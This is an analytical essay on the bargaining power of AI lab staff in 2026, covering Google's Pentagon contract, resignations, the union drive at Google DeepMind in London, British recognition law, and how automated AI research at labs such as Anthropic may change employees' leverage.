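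A single star is more reliable than a small group that needs every member, and a group with members to spare is more reliable than either. But people's decisions are linked, which makes the large group less reliable than the 83% estimate. Turner's backers were linked in the worst way, because they had agreed to act only if Dean did. They would have strengthened his threat, but they couldn't help once he declined to make one.

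Members of a coalition could reduce the uncertainty by each signing a promise to resign that took effect only when enough others had signed. OpenAI's staff did something like this in 2023, when everyone could watch the number of signatures rise. The August departures show that money does not always divide a group. Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le all left together despite Pichai's efforts. But they were leaving for their own company, and each probably wanted the others there, whereas senior staff who resigned over a contract would have shared only their objection to it.

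### Why the 2018 result was not repeated

The letter to Pichai gathered about 1,000 signatures, a DeepMind researcher told Nolan. That was a quarter of the number who protested against Project Maven, and less than 1% of the 135,000 people Alphabet employed in 2020. But the signers were well placed. When about 560 people had signed, roughly two-fifths worked at DeepMind and another two-fifths in the cloud division, according to ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. More than 20 were directors, senior directors or vice presidents, according to an AFP story in The News (2026).

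Organising had become harder since Maven. Google had closed many of the internal forums that staff used in 2018. In April 2024 it fired 50 employees after protests over its ties to the Israeli government, and Pichai told staff that Google was "a business" and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics", according to Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*. Laura Nolan, the engineer who had resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had also weakened workers, and that companies hoped AI might replace some engineers. Google never announced the Pentagon contract internally. Turner learned of it from a group chat, and the DeepMind researcher said that some colleagues did not know there was a letter.

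These obstacles help explain why fewer people signed, but a larger letter might also have failed. In 2018, Google was deciding whether to renew a small contract, and if it refused, the Pentagon could only take its business elsewhere. By the time of the 2026 contract, the government had just tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor. If Google feared the same treatment, as OpenAI may have, refusing the contract could have been a greater risk than losing everyone who signed the letter.

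Rivals' decisions also made a refusal by Google less useful. xAI and OpenAI had already accepted similar terms. The Pentagon later reached agreements with eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia, and a senior Pentagon official said it would "never again" rely on a single AI provider. Turner accepts that xAI would have supplied the military whatever Google did. He thinks Google might have built a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic if it had shown some independence earlier. That was most feasible in February, before OpenAI signed.

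Google's executives could also see that Palantir had taken over Maven, the work Google gave up in 2018. The Next Web puts Palantir's investment in the programme at $13 billion. Pichai is not known to have mentioned this, but it would have made the earlier concession look expensive.

Fear of retaliation can't be the whole explanation, because Google was moving towards military work before the Pentagon threatened Anthropic. It dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025 and agreed that December to supply Gemini to the Defense Department. At a DeepMind staff meeting in January 2026, an executive said the company was "leaning more" into national security work, according to TechSpot. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google in 2023, speculated that fear of the Trump administration was also behind the dropped pledge, but said he had no inside information. The simplest reading is that Google's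 leaders already wanted the business and that the treatment of Anthropic made refusing it look dangerous. Staff in 2026 therefore had to overcome fear of retaliation as well as the desire for business they had faced in 2018.

### Hassabis's case for a seat at the table

Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs, defended the deal to staff, writing that "staying engaged with governments" would help democracies benefit from responsible technologies (The Verge Today, *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*). The company also said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of firms that support national security (Washington Examiner, *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026).

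Hassabis had argued more fully for working from within. When he sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, he got a promise that its AI would not serve military purposes. He later tried to put DeepMind under a semi-independent board, but Pichai refused. In a passage Turner quotes from the book *The Infinity Machine*, Hassabis said that in a crisis, a board "probably wouldn't do the right thing" and principles written years in advance would probably draw the lines in the wrong places. He decided it was better to earn the trust of Google's leaders, so that he would be part of the discussion when a safety issue came up.

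Hassabis applied the same logic to the weapons pledge. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), he said Google's values had not changed and that a project's benefits still had to "substantially outweigh the risks of harm". That test lets a company respond to circumstances it did not foresee. He thought the world had become much more dangerous since 2018, and that nobody could take the survival of democratic values for granted.

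Turner replies that a person at the table is under the same pressure in a crisis as a board would be. That person also has shares in the company and friends among its leaders, and nobody outside can hear what they say. Turner's proposal was meant to make the company's decisions visible to its staff so that they would not have to rely on anyone's good intentions. He also argues that a principle should settle some questions in advance, so that a company can't talk itself out of it later. Finally, he points out that Hassabis was at the table for the Pentagon contract, which contains no binding concession to the staff who objected.

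The last point is strong but not conclusive, because Hassabis may not have wanted such a concession. At the January meeting he said he was comfortable with Google's position, and gave cybersecurity and biosecurity as areas where it made sense to support elected governments. If he agreed with the contract, its terms are weak evidence of how much influence he had. Employees relied on him to represent their objections, but he may not have shared them. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer in Britain, told Bloomberg that the company had responded to concerns by encouraging staff to trust its leaders, but that it was "all left very broad", according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

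Google's internal checks had recently stopped one military project. On February 11 the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. It blamed a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg showed that the decision followed an ethics review. This is the best evidence for Hassabis's approach, although nobody has reported that he was responsible. Such a review works when a customer describes a project and asks for help with it. Under the April contract, the Pentagon can use Gemini in new ways without telling Google, so Google may not get the chance to review them.

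Influence that depends on one person's position also ends when that person leaves it, and Hassabis stepped down less than four months after the contract became public.

### What it cost the people who objected

Turner resigned. He said he would probably have stayed a few months longer if Google had not signed, but after it did he could not bring himself to work. He turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he published his account. The OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) recorded the account in mid-July. An AI safety researcher from DeepMind could surely have found another well-paid job, so he had a good outside option and chose not to use it. Google could let him go without much harm to itself, since he described himself as one of hundreds of research scientists there.

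He knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android, who said management had "lost its moral compass". By August, Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that multiple employees had publicly said they resigned over the contract. No reported total is close to the dozen who left over Maven.

The letter's signers are not known to have suffered for signing it. Dean, who had openly sided with a company the Pentagon was punishing, kept his job, and Google tried hard to retain him five months later. He could evidently disagree with Google in public safely, but it is unknown how much further he could have gone.

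Google did lose many senior AI researchers that summer. Three current and two former DeepMind employees told Fortune (2026) that the researchers left because of cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, low morale, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public.

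## The union drive at Google DeepMind in London

Some of Turner's colleagues in London were organising as many people as they could while he looked for one person Google could not do without. They want union recognition, which would oblige Google to negotiate with a union representing a defined group of staff. In November 2026 two unions asked a government body to clear the way for a vote among about 1,000 DeepMind employees. If the unions win, staff will have a legal standing that the signers of open letters lacked. But British law would require Google to negotiate only about pay, hours and holiday, and the campaign is mainly about military contracts.

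### From the weapons pledge to an arbitration committee

The drive began in February 2025, when Google dropped its pledge on weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of a Wired report. One engineer left flyers around DeepMind's London offices asking colleagues whether their pay was worth providing AI to the Israeli military. He also emailed them about the pledge and urged them to unionise. He has since filed a legal claim for unfair dismissal, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Google concluded after meetings with his manager that he had resigned. He denies this, and DeepMind disputes his account.

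By spring 2026 the Communication Workers Union (CWU) had enough members at DeepMind to hold a vote on whether to seek recognition. Fortune (2026) reported that 98% backed the bid. That figure is a share of CWU members at DeepMind, not of all staff, and the number of members is not public. If there were 150 and all of them voted, 98% would be 147 people, or about 15% of the staff whom the unions want to represent. (Most accounts date the vote to April, but the union's own announcement puts it in May.)

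On May 5, a week after news of the Pentagon contract broke, staff asked Google to recognise the CWU and Unite, another large British union, as their joint representatives. They sent the request to Debbie Weinstein, a senior Google executive, according to Tech Newsday's *Google DeepMind staff in London push to unionize over military AI concerns* (2026). Google replied on the last of the ten working days it had to answer. A spokesperson told AFP that the company had declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but had "offered to meet via ACAS", the state-backed conciliation service, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. The Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) called the coming talks with management a historic first.

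The refusal opened a period of 20 working days for talks, which the two sides could agree to extend (Muvija M, 2026, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*). Without an extension, it would have ended in mid-June. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, told Wired that management had sent human resources and labour relations staff, who treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind's spokesman Tom Hewett said the company had acted in good faith and had listened both to staff who wanted a union and to staff who opposed one. Both accounts could be true if Google attended in good faith but sent nobody with the authority to discuss a military contract.

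On November 12, almost six months after the refusal, the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), which settles recognition disputes in Britain, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. The committee is not known to have ordered a ballot or set a date, though the organisers told colleagues to expect a vote in the coming months, and *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) referred on December 1 to an "upcoming union election".

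### How statutory recognition works

An employer can recognise a union at any time by agreement. If it refuses, the union can try to compel it through a procedure with five stages:

1. **Request.** The union writes to the employer, and the two sides have a limited period in which to reach an agreement. DeepMind's staff have completed this stage.
2. **Application.** The union applies to the CAC and has to show a minimum level of support. The usual test is that at least 10% of the proposed group already belong to the union. It also used to need evidence that a majority would probably favour recognition, a requirement that Parliament abolished in the Employment Rights Act 2025.
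3. **Bargaining unit.** The two sides try to agree on the bargaining unit, the group of staff for whom the union would negotiate. If they can't, the CAC decides.
4. **Ballot.** The people in the unit vote. The union wins if more of them vote yes than no. Under the old rule the yes votes also had to come from at least 40% of everyone in the unit. The CAC can skip the ballot if most of the unit already belong to the union.
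5. **Bargaining.** The employer must negotiate with the union about pay, hours and holiday. If they cannot agree on how to do so, the CAC can impose a legally binding procedure. The employer has to meet the union and consider its proposals, but it does not have to accept them.

The third stage can decide the result. Google has about 7,000 employees in Britain, according to *Google Rejects UK Union Recognition but Offers ACAS-Led Talks*. If 400 had joined the unions, they would make up 40% of a 1,000-person unit at DeepMind but less than 6% of the British workforce, too few to pass the 10% test. Wired described the proposed unit as roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles, whereas Steinhorn counted 1,200 employees in the London office, so some researchers who don't work on products may be outside the unit.

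A dispute over the bargaining unit also takes time. The CWU's technology branch has another case before the CAC, about British staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, because the two sides could not agree on whether the unit should include managers. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) reported that the CAC would hold a hearing on October 29 and expected to decide by November 20. The CWU and Unite also know the procedure from an earlier application covering another part of Google, Google UK Limited. The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) lists that application separately.

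The new ballot rule makes it much easier to win with a low turnout. DeepMind's organisers told Steinhorn they hoped that more than half of the 1,200 staff would vote and that most of those would vote yes. That would take only 301 yes votes out of 601, a quarter of the office, whereas the old rule would have required 480. But a union that only a quarter of the staff voted for would struggle to convince Google that the rest would join a strike, so its leverage depends more on the number of yes votes than on whether it wins.

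The unions could also lose. Workers at Rockstar Games voted against a recognition deal in November 2026, days after the company released *Grand Theft Auto VI* (Kerr, 2026, *Rockstar workers vote against union recognition deal*).

Google has been more accommodating to a different union, Prospect. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early November Google agreed to let Prospect recruit at its British offices, including the one at King's Cross in London. Law360's *Google Inks Deal With Prospect Union Under New UK Rules* noted that the agreement came days after new rules gave unions access to workplaces. The law had therefore just made it difficult for Google to refuse. The agreement lets Prospect talk to staff but doesn't oblige Google to bargain with it.

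### What staff want and what Google has to discuss

The CWU said in May that the DeepMind workers wanted to end Israel's and the US military's use of Google's AI, according to Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Staff in London Launch Union Drive Over Military AI Deals* listed three specific demands: a restored ban on AI weapons and mass-surveillance tools, independent ethics oversight, and the right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

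Google says collective bargaining covers pay, hours and holiday, which is correct for bargaining imposed by the CAC. Even if the unions won the ballot, Google could lawfully decline to discuss the Pentagon. A voluntary agreement can cover anything the two sides choose, so staff could have gained more on policy from the failed talks than they can directly from the CAC.

A British union can call a strike without recognition, but it must first ballot the members it wants to call out. The law protects the strikers only if the dispute is wholly or mainly about matters such as terms of employment, dismissals or the allocation of work. A strike to make Google cancel a contract might count as political and lose that protection.

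| Demand | Would recognition oblige Google to negotiate? | Could staff lawfully strike over it? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher pay or more holiday | Yes | Yes |
| A right to refuse projects | No | Probably, as a term of employment |
| Independent ethics oversight | No | Doubtful |
| A ban on weapons and surveillance work | No | Doubtful |

The right to refuse projects is the most promising of the ethical demands for other reasons too. It is close to an individual employment term, since Google could grant it to each employee without giving up any customer. If 50 out of 1,000 people declined a project, their colleagues could do the work, but if 600 declined, the project would stop. Staff would then have achieved through individual choices what Google refused to put in a policy. In 2018 nine engineers delayed a security feature by refusing to work on it, even though they had no formal right to refuse.

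But such a right is hard to apply to a general-purpose model. Staff told Steinhorn that they wanted to be able to withdraw their work from technology that could help governments kill civilians indiscriminately or conduct surveillance. Most of them do not work on a separate military product. The Pentagon uses Gemini, so an engineer who makes Gemini better at reading images also improves it for the Pentagon. To avoid helping the military, she would have to refuse to work on Gemini at all, and Google would be unlikely to keep paying a Gemini engineer who did that.

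Independent oversight would take more control from managers. Google is instead moving a 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs department, which critics fear will reduce the team's access and independence, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*.

Recognition could still help staff pursue these demands indirectly, because the union could offer to give up part of a pay claim in exchange for a policy. If 1,000 people accepted £10,000 a year less than Google was prepared to pay, Google would save £10 million a year, which might be more than a modest right of refusal would cost. Staff would have to value the policy more than the money, and members who voted for a union to raise their pay might object.

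### Would a research strike hurt?

The organisers have proposed a "research strike", in which staff would temporarily stop work on Google's core AI products, including Gemini, according to JBizNews' *Google DeepMind UK Staff Move to Unionize* (2026). Staff might continue other research. Google could refuse this arrangement, because British employers can generally reject partial work and withhold pay.

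A strike would not shut Gemini down, because a finished model can answer questions without the people who trained it, and Google also has Gemini teams in California. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who supported the union before she resigned, told Steinhorn that AI systems need continuous maintenance and that the companies "cannot afford strikes". Her argument is more convincing for a long strike than for a short one, since the main damage in the first week would probably be to work on the next model.

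Delay could hurt Google because it was already behind. In August, Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) described it as struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reported the same month on DeepMind's exhausted staff and its difficulties with its models. DeepMind would also struggle to replace staff during a strike. Staff told Steinhorn that the technology was changing so fast that the model a new employee was training to work on might be obsolete before she finished. Google might need a few months to replace an engineer, so losing her would do much more harm in the short term than over a year.

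The cost of a strike to Google depends mainly on how much of the London work other teams can do. Suppose Google spends $10 billion a year on computing for Gemini, or about $190 million a week, and 600 people in London strike. If teams elsewhere cover for them and Google gets a tenth less value from its chips, it loses $19 million a week. It also saves almost $5 million a week in pay if the strikers earn an average of $400,000 a year, so its net loss is about $15 million a week. In the earlier example, the Pentagon contract was worth $350 million to Google, counting the retaliation it avoided by signing. Staff would have to strike for more than five months to cost Google that much. If they instead ran a training step that nobody else could run, and Google lost half the value of the computing, its net loss would be about $90 million a week. The total would reach $350 million in under four weeks,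 and each striker would lose about $31,000 in pay.

A strike also suits people who can't easily resign. DeepMind has used noncompete clauses that keep some departing staff out of the industry for up to a year, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). A year away from the field makes an outside offer less attractive and a threat to join a rival less believable. A striker can return to the same job and unvested shares when the dispute ends.

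Liguori said that the staff were not close to a strike, but a credible threat of one can still be useful. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind has had no layoffs for years because its human resources team worries about losing people. If that is right, managers already believe that losing large numbers of ordinary London staff would harm the company.

### A movement without leaders

No star researcher is publicly known to have joined the union drive, though one might have joined without outsiders knowing, because the current employees who speak to reporters do so anonymously. The two who spoke to Steinhorn said they had drawn partly on the "faceless" student movement in Serbia, which organised mass protests without a leader or well-known personality.

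Turner's plan depended on Jeff Dean and failed when Dean did not act. The London campaign, by contrast, has no leader whom the company could dismiss or offer a retention bonus, and no single person's doubts or departure can end it. The unions still filed their application three weeks after Liguori resigned in October.

As with open letters, anonymity can lead Google to underestimate the organisers. A ballot partly solves this problem because it keeps each vote secret while producing a count that Google cannot dispute. Google would still not know who was willing to strike until staff did so.

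Stars have less financial reason to avoid joint bargaining here, because the staff are organising mainly over how their work is used. The unions could also negotiate minimum terms and leave stars free to ask for more, as players' unions do in American professional sport. A few senior Gemini researchers could do more damage by striking than hundreds of their colleagues, particularly just before an important training run. But they would give up influence inside the company that their colleagues never had, and some may agree with Hassabis that this influence is more useful than striking.

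### Sofia Liguori and the lifelong gag

Liguori joined DeepMind in May 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity through the grid more efficiently. She says in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) that while on maternity leave she learned about Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to the Israeli government. When she returned in August 2025, she wrote to her team about it and asked to discuss it at a meeting, but a senior manager refused. She posted news articles in internal channels and says Google deleted those containing the word "genocide".

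The day after news of the Pentagon contract broke in April 2026, a Google DeepMind engineer stopped working, using sick leave and holiday for what *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) called a personal sick-out. She formally resigned on October 20. In a letter to colleagues, she wrote that she no longer believed their technology would have "a net positive impact on society".

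Her employment contract forbade her from criticising Google for the rest of her life, but she spoke to the press anyway. She told Breese that she had always been prepared for Google to fire her, but that the risk of a lawsuit from one of the world's richest companies was different. In an Ette Media interview, *'Public still unaware of Google's complicity'* (2026), she encouraged others to take the same risk.

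Another DeepMind researcher resigned in October over military work, and the two departures led British colleagues to check their own contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). They found the same clause. Walker's *Google DeepMind faces protest over contracts that ban criticism for life* (2026) reported that dozens joined an internal discussion about it, some of them referring to Orwell's *1984*. Their concern went beyond military contracts, because the clause could also discourage researchers from warning the public about dangerous AI. British law protects people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, but a researcher who thinks a lawful project is too risky may not qualify.

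About two weeks after Liguori's resignation, a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. Google had also removed the lifelong restriction from new employees' contracts, but it left existing contracts unchanged, and staff objected to relying on an executive's word. *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* (Schimkowitz, 2026) quotes one who told the Washington Post that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". By December 1, Steinhorn reported that Google was looking to amend the old contracts too. Google is not known to have done so yet.

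Liguori got this result even though she wasn't hard to replace. She didn't work on Gemini, and Google apparently coped without her for nearly six months. Her leverage came from publicity, as it did for the people who exposed OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024, and the concession again cost the company little money. Google kept both the Pentagon contract and Nimbus, the reasons she left.

The concession may still help the union, because staff who resign can now tell reporters why, as those who left over Maven did, with less fear of a lawsuit. Employees also told Steinhorn that the bad publicity had made management more cautious towards the organisers. They said DeepMind had earlier tried to discourage support by claiming that unions were undemocratic.

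### The position in the United States

Google's American staff can join the Alphabet Workers Union, which launched in January 2021 as part of the Communications Workers of America. It accepts contractors as well as employees, and they can join without the support of a majority of their colleagues. But US law requires an employer to bargain with a union only if it has majority support in a defined unit. The Alphabet Workers Union began without that support and is not known to have won it among Google's AI researchers. It can campaign and help members in disputes, but Google doesn't have to negotiate with it over the researchers' pay or military contracts. Even a union with a majority would have trouble forcing talks about which customers Google serves, since American law leaves most such decisions to management.

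The DeepMind organisers hope that staff at the British offices of OpenAI and Anthropic will copy their approach. In the United States, only 3.7% of workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to unions, according to official figures that Steinhorn cites. One organiser told Steinhorn that American AI workers worry more about the technology's threat to humanity than about military contracts, and thought that this worry might be enough to start a union movement there. The organiser also said that some Anthropic employees were becoming interested in organising, partly over how the company's governance might concentrate power.

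## How automated AI research changes staff leverage

Staff organising at Google DeepMind told Steinhorn that they should unionise now, before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable too. Until recently, the only substitute for an AI researcher was another researcher. If a lab can get an absent employee's work done by running more copies of a model, she becomes cheaper to replace and can win less by threatening to leave or strike. But if she directs many copies at once, her departure may hurt the lab more than it would have before.

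### What Anthropic's figures measure

Anthropic is the best-documented case. Its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to an October securities filing summarized in LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). In an amended filing, Anthropic added that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026).

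Both figures measure the amount of code, not its value. Thomas Kwa of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argues that work other than coding remains a bottleneck (some of his colleagues disagree with his model). Suppose an engineer used to spend half her week writing code and half deciding what to build and checking the results. If every project needs both, a tool that writes code instantly lets her finish at most twice as many projects. If she contributes 45 times as much code, most of it must go into longer programs or experiments she wouldn't have bothered with before.

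The second measure better indicates how replaceable staff are. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise, according to Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. Anthropic put the share done in "collaboration" with Claude at about 90%, which must include the 26%. It used its own models to rate the work. The estimate doesn't cover who chose the tasks, and the 74% that people still led may include the most important work.

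METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and interviewed roughly 15 employees to estimate how AI was affecting the pace of progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. Their estimates of the new pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how they analysed the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

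Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of that acceleration to AI. He argues that Anthropic would have given its faster researchers more computing power for experiments, and that this accounts for much of the speedup. Even on his account, AI has made the existing staff considerably more productive, which could strengthen or weaken their bargaining power.

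### Engineers and the people who choose directions

Automated AI research may make ordinary engineers easier to replace and the people who choose research directions scarcer. METR's tests of public models give this some support. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On new tasks with checkable answers, this length is now up to 27 hours and has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

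The same models did worse on tasks that required judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A developer can train a model on millions of coding problems because a computer can check the answers, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was good.

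The engineer described earlier could earn $540,000 elsewhere, and her employer would lose $640,000 if she left. Most of that loss was the salary of a human substitute. If AI agents could do her job for $200,000 a year in computing, replacing her would cost far less than matching her outside offer, and the lab would let her leave. The outside offer would soon fall too, because rival labs have similar agents. But someone who chooses research directions well would gain leverage, because a lab could test her ideas with far more agents than it ever had engineers.

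It is less clear that the ability to choose research directions will stay scarce. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports tests that compared Claude's choice of the next research step with a human's. Claude's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Picking the next experiment in a project is a much narrower task than deciding which project to start, so this result is compatible with METR's. But many well-paid researchers spend their days picking the next experiment. If that skill stops being scarce, they may end up in the same position as the engineers, and the group that gains may be smaller than today's few hundred stars.

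### Whether both groups lose

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to overtake star researchers as well. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They define this roughly as AI so capable that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. One of the forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024. He had previously expected such AI sooner than the others did, but had given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029.

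The biggest reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which the forecasters took to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. If Tadepalli is right about AI's share, the figure is below 1.5. Their other methods included extrapolating Anthropic's automation figures, which gave late 2027, and extrapolating staff estimates of how much AI sped up their work, which gave mid-2028. Much of the data comes from one company, so the agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems. Still, the forecast doesn't depend on a single trend, and the forecasters had been too cautious before. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November.

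A company could pass this threshold and still need its researchers. Suppose AI alone would produce 60 units of research, the best researchers without AI would produce 50, and the two together produce 100. The company would keep the AI if it had to choose, but it can use both, and it would lose 40 units if the researchers walked out. They would lose their leverage only when AI alone can produce nearly as much as AI and people together, which might happen months or years after the forecasters' threshold.

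Labs have strong reasons to automate AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to have AI build its own successors, which Anthropic says it must do to keep up with its rivals. In July, more than 1,100 lab employees signed in support of making a slower pace possible. Whatever their reasons for signing, a slower pace would also prolong their own bargaining power.

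### Fewer people, each costlier to lose

Each employee now supervises more work. Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who runs the team behind Anthropic's coding tool, submitted 27 code changes one day and 22 the next, all written by Claude. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering, nearly six for each of its roughly 5,300 employees, many of whom do neither. The company suggested in a mid-2026 report, covered by The Decoder, that 100 people could do the work of 10,000, and it identified human code review as the new bottleneck.

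Suppose 2,000 people direct $10 billion a year of research computing, or $5 million each. If one of them leaves and the lab gets a fifth less value from her share for three months while a successor learns the work, the lab loses $250,000. If automation let 200 people direct the same computing, each would be responsible for $50 million, and the same departure would cost the lab $2.5 million, ten times as much.

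But agents can also make handovers faster. If their records are good enough that a successor needs only a week to take over, the loss falls to about $190,000, less than it was before automation. Leverage will therefore stay with people whose knowledge isn't written down where an agent can read it. Some of them may delay writing it down to protect that leverage.

### Hiring, pay and layoffs in 2026

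So far, frontier labs have mostly behaved as though people were becoming more valuable. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, said the company had hired many more people because Claude helped them get more done, TechSpot reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar argument in 2025, saying that a company where Claude writes 90% of the code usually needs just as many engineers, who move to review and harder problems, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. Both men sell Claude and have reason to play down job losses, but Anthropic has in fact hired more people.

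Pay is still high too. Anthropic's staff cost it more than $100,000 per person per month in November. Buyers were still paying for teams in August, when Nvidia offered jobs to nearly all of Poolside's technical staff as part of a $6 billion licensing deal. Nvidia probably would not have wanted all 109 people if a few stars and some agents could have done the work.

This evidence has two weaknesses. First, a fast-growing company may need more staff even as each employee becomes more productive. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in the third quarter, by Mowshowitz's figures. If each employee can do twice as much, a company needs 50% more employees when its work triples, but half as many when its work stays the same. Second, a lab in a close race may pay a great deal for a year of someone's work even if it expects not to need them afterwards, so high pay in 2026 is compatible with a forecast that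 AI will replace researchers in 2027.

Larger technology companies, including Block, Meta and Amazon, have laid off tens of thousands of people in the name of streamlining, which TechSpot contrasted with Rao's account. Companies sometimes blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway, but the cuts still weaken the outside options of engineers everywhere. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the cuts had already made protest harder at Google by May. Staff can lose leverage before AI replaces anyone if enough of them believe it soon will.

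In 2026, the third possibility fits the frontier labs best, and the first fits the wider industry. Neither is stable if models keep improving at their current rate.

### Could a strike still stop the work?

Tadepalli borrows a simple model of research from Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress depends on labour, whether human or AI, and on computing for experiments:

progress = labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

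Between February and August, the share of Anthropic's progress that a total staff stoppage would have halted may have fallen from nearly all to about half. In February, Claude led 1% of the work. If all staff had stopped and Claude had carried on with that share, progress would have fallen to 8% of its usual level. In August, Claude led 26%, so the same stoppage would have cut labour to 26% of its usual level and progress to about 48%. Unless the company ran more agents, 48% is an upper limit, because Claude led that work under human supervision and the supervisors would also have been on strike.

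A partial strike is more realistic. In the earlier example, a strike by 600 DeepMind staff in London cost Google about $19 million a week in output, and its total cost had to reach $350 million to match the Pentagon contract. If AI agents do some of the strikers' work, Google loses less output but still saves all of the strikers' pay.

| Strikers' work that agents cover | Output lost per week | Pay saved per week | Net cost per week | Time to reach $350 million |
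|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $19 million | $4.6 million | $14.4 million | About 24 weeks |
| Half | $9.5 million | $4.6 million | $4.9 million | About 71 weeks |
| Three-quarters | $4.8 million | $4.6 million | $0.2 million | Decades |

A strike therefore becomes ineffective long before agents can do the whole job. British law forbids agencies from supplying temporary workers to cover for strikers, but doesn't stop an employer from running more software.

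Staff could still do a lot of damage by striking at a bottleneck. If people must review code before a lab uses it, the agents' work would pile up when the reviewers went on strike. Management could respond by dropping the review, so a strike over safety might leave thousands of agents running with less supervision. The strikers could ask the lab to pause the agents as well, but management would decide.

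### Organising early

The DeepMind organisers are right that delay is risky. Union recognition could outlast their ability to strike, but a union that can't hurt Google may get little more than meetings. The organisers would need to turn their present leverage into lasting terms fairly quickly.

Automation also changes which terms are worth bargaining for. Once AI agents can do the work that people decline, a right to refuse projects still protects an engineer's conscience but no longer affects what Google builds. Independent oversight or a ban on weapons work would apply whether people or agents did the work, but these are the demands Google can most easily refuse to discuss.

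Anthropic's employees are getting a form of influence that doesn't depend on being hard to replace. The *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) creates a class of shares for employees other than the co-founders. These shares carry votes on certain limited matters but have no financial value. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that elects most of the board. An employee's vote counts the same even if Claude can do her job. But the votes give staff a say alongside the founders, not against them, and if the company needed fewer employees, it could choose which ones to keep.

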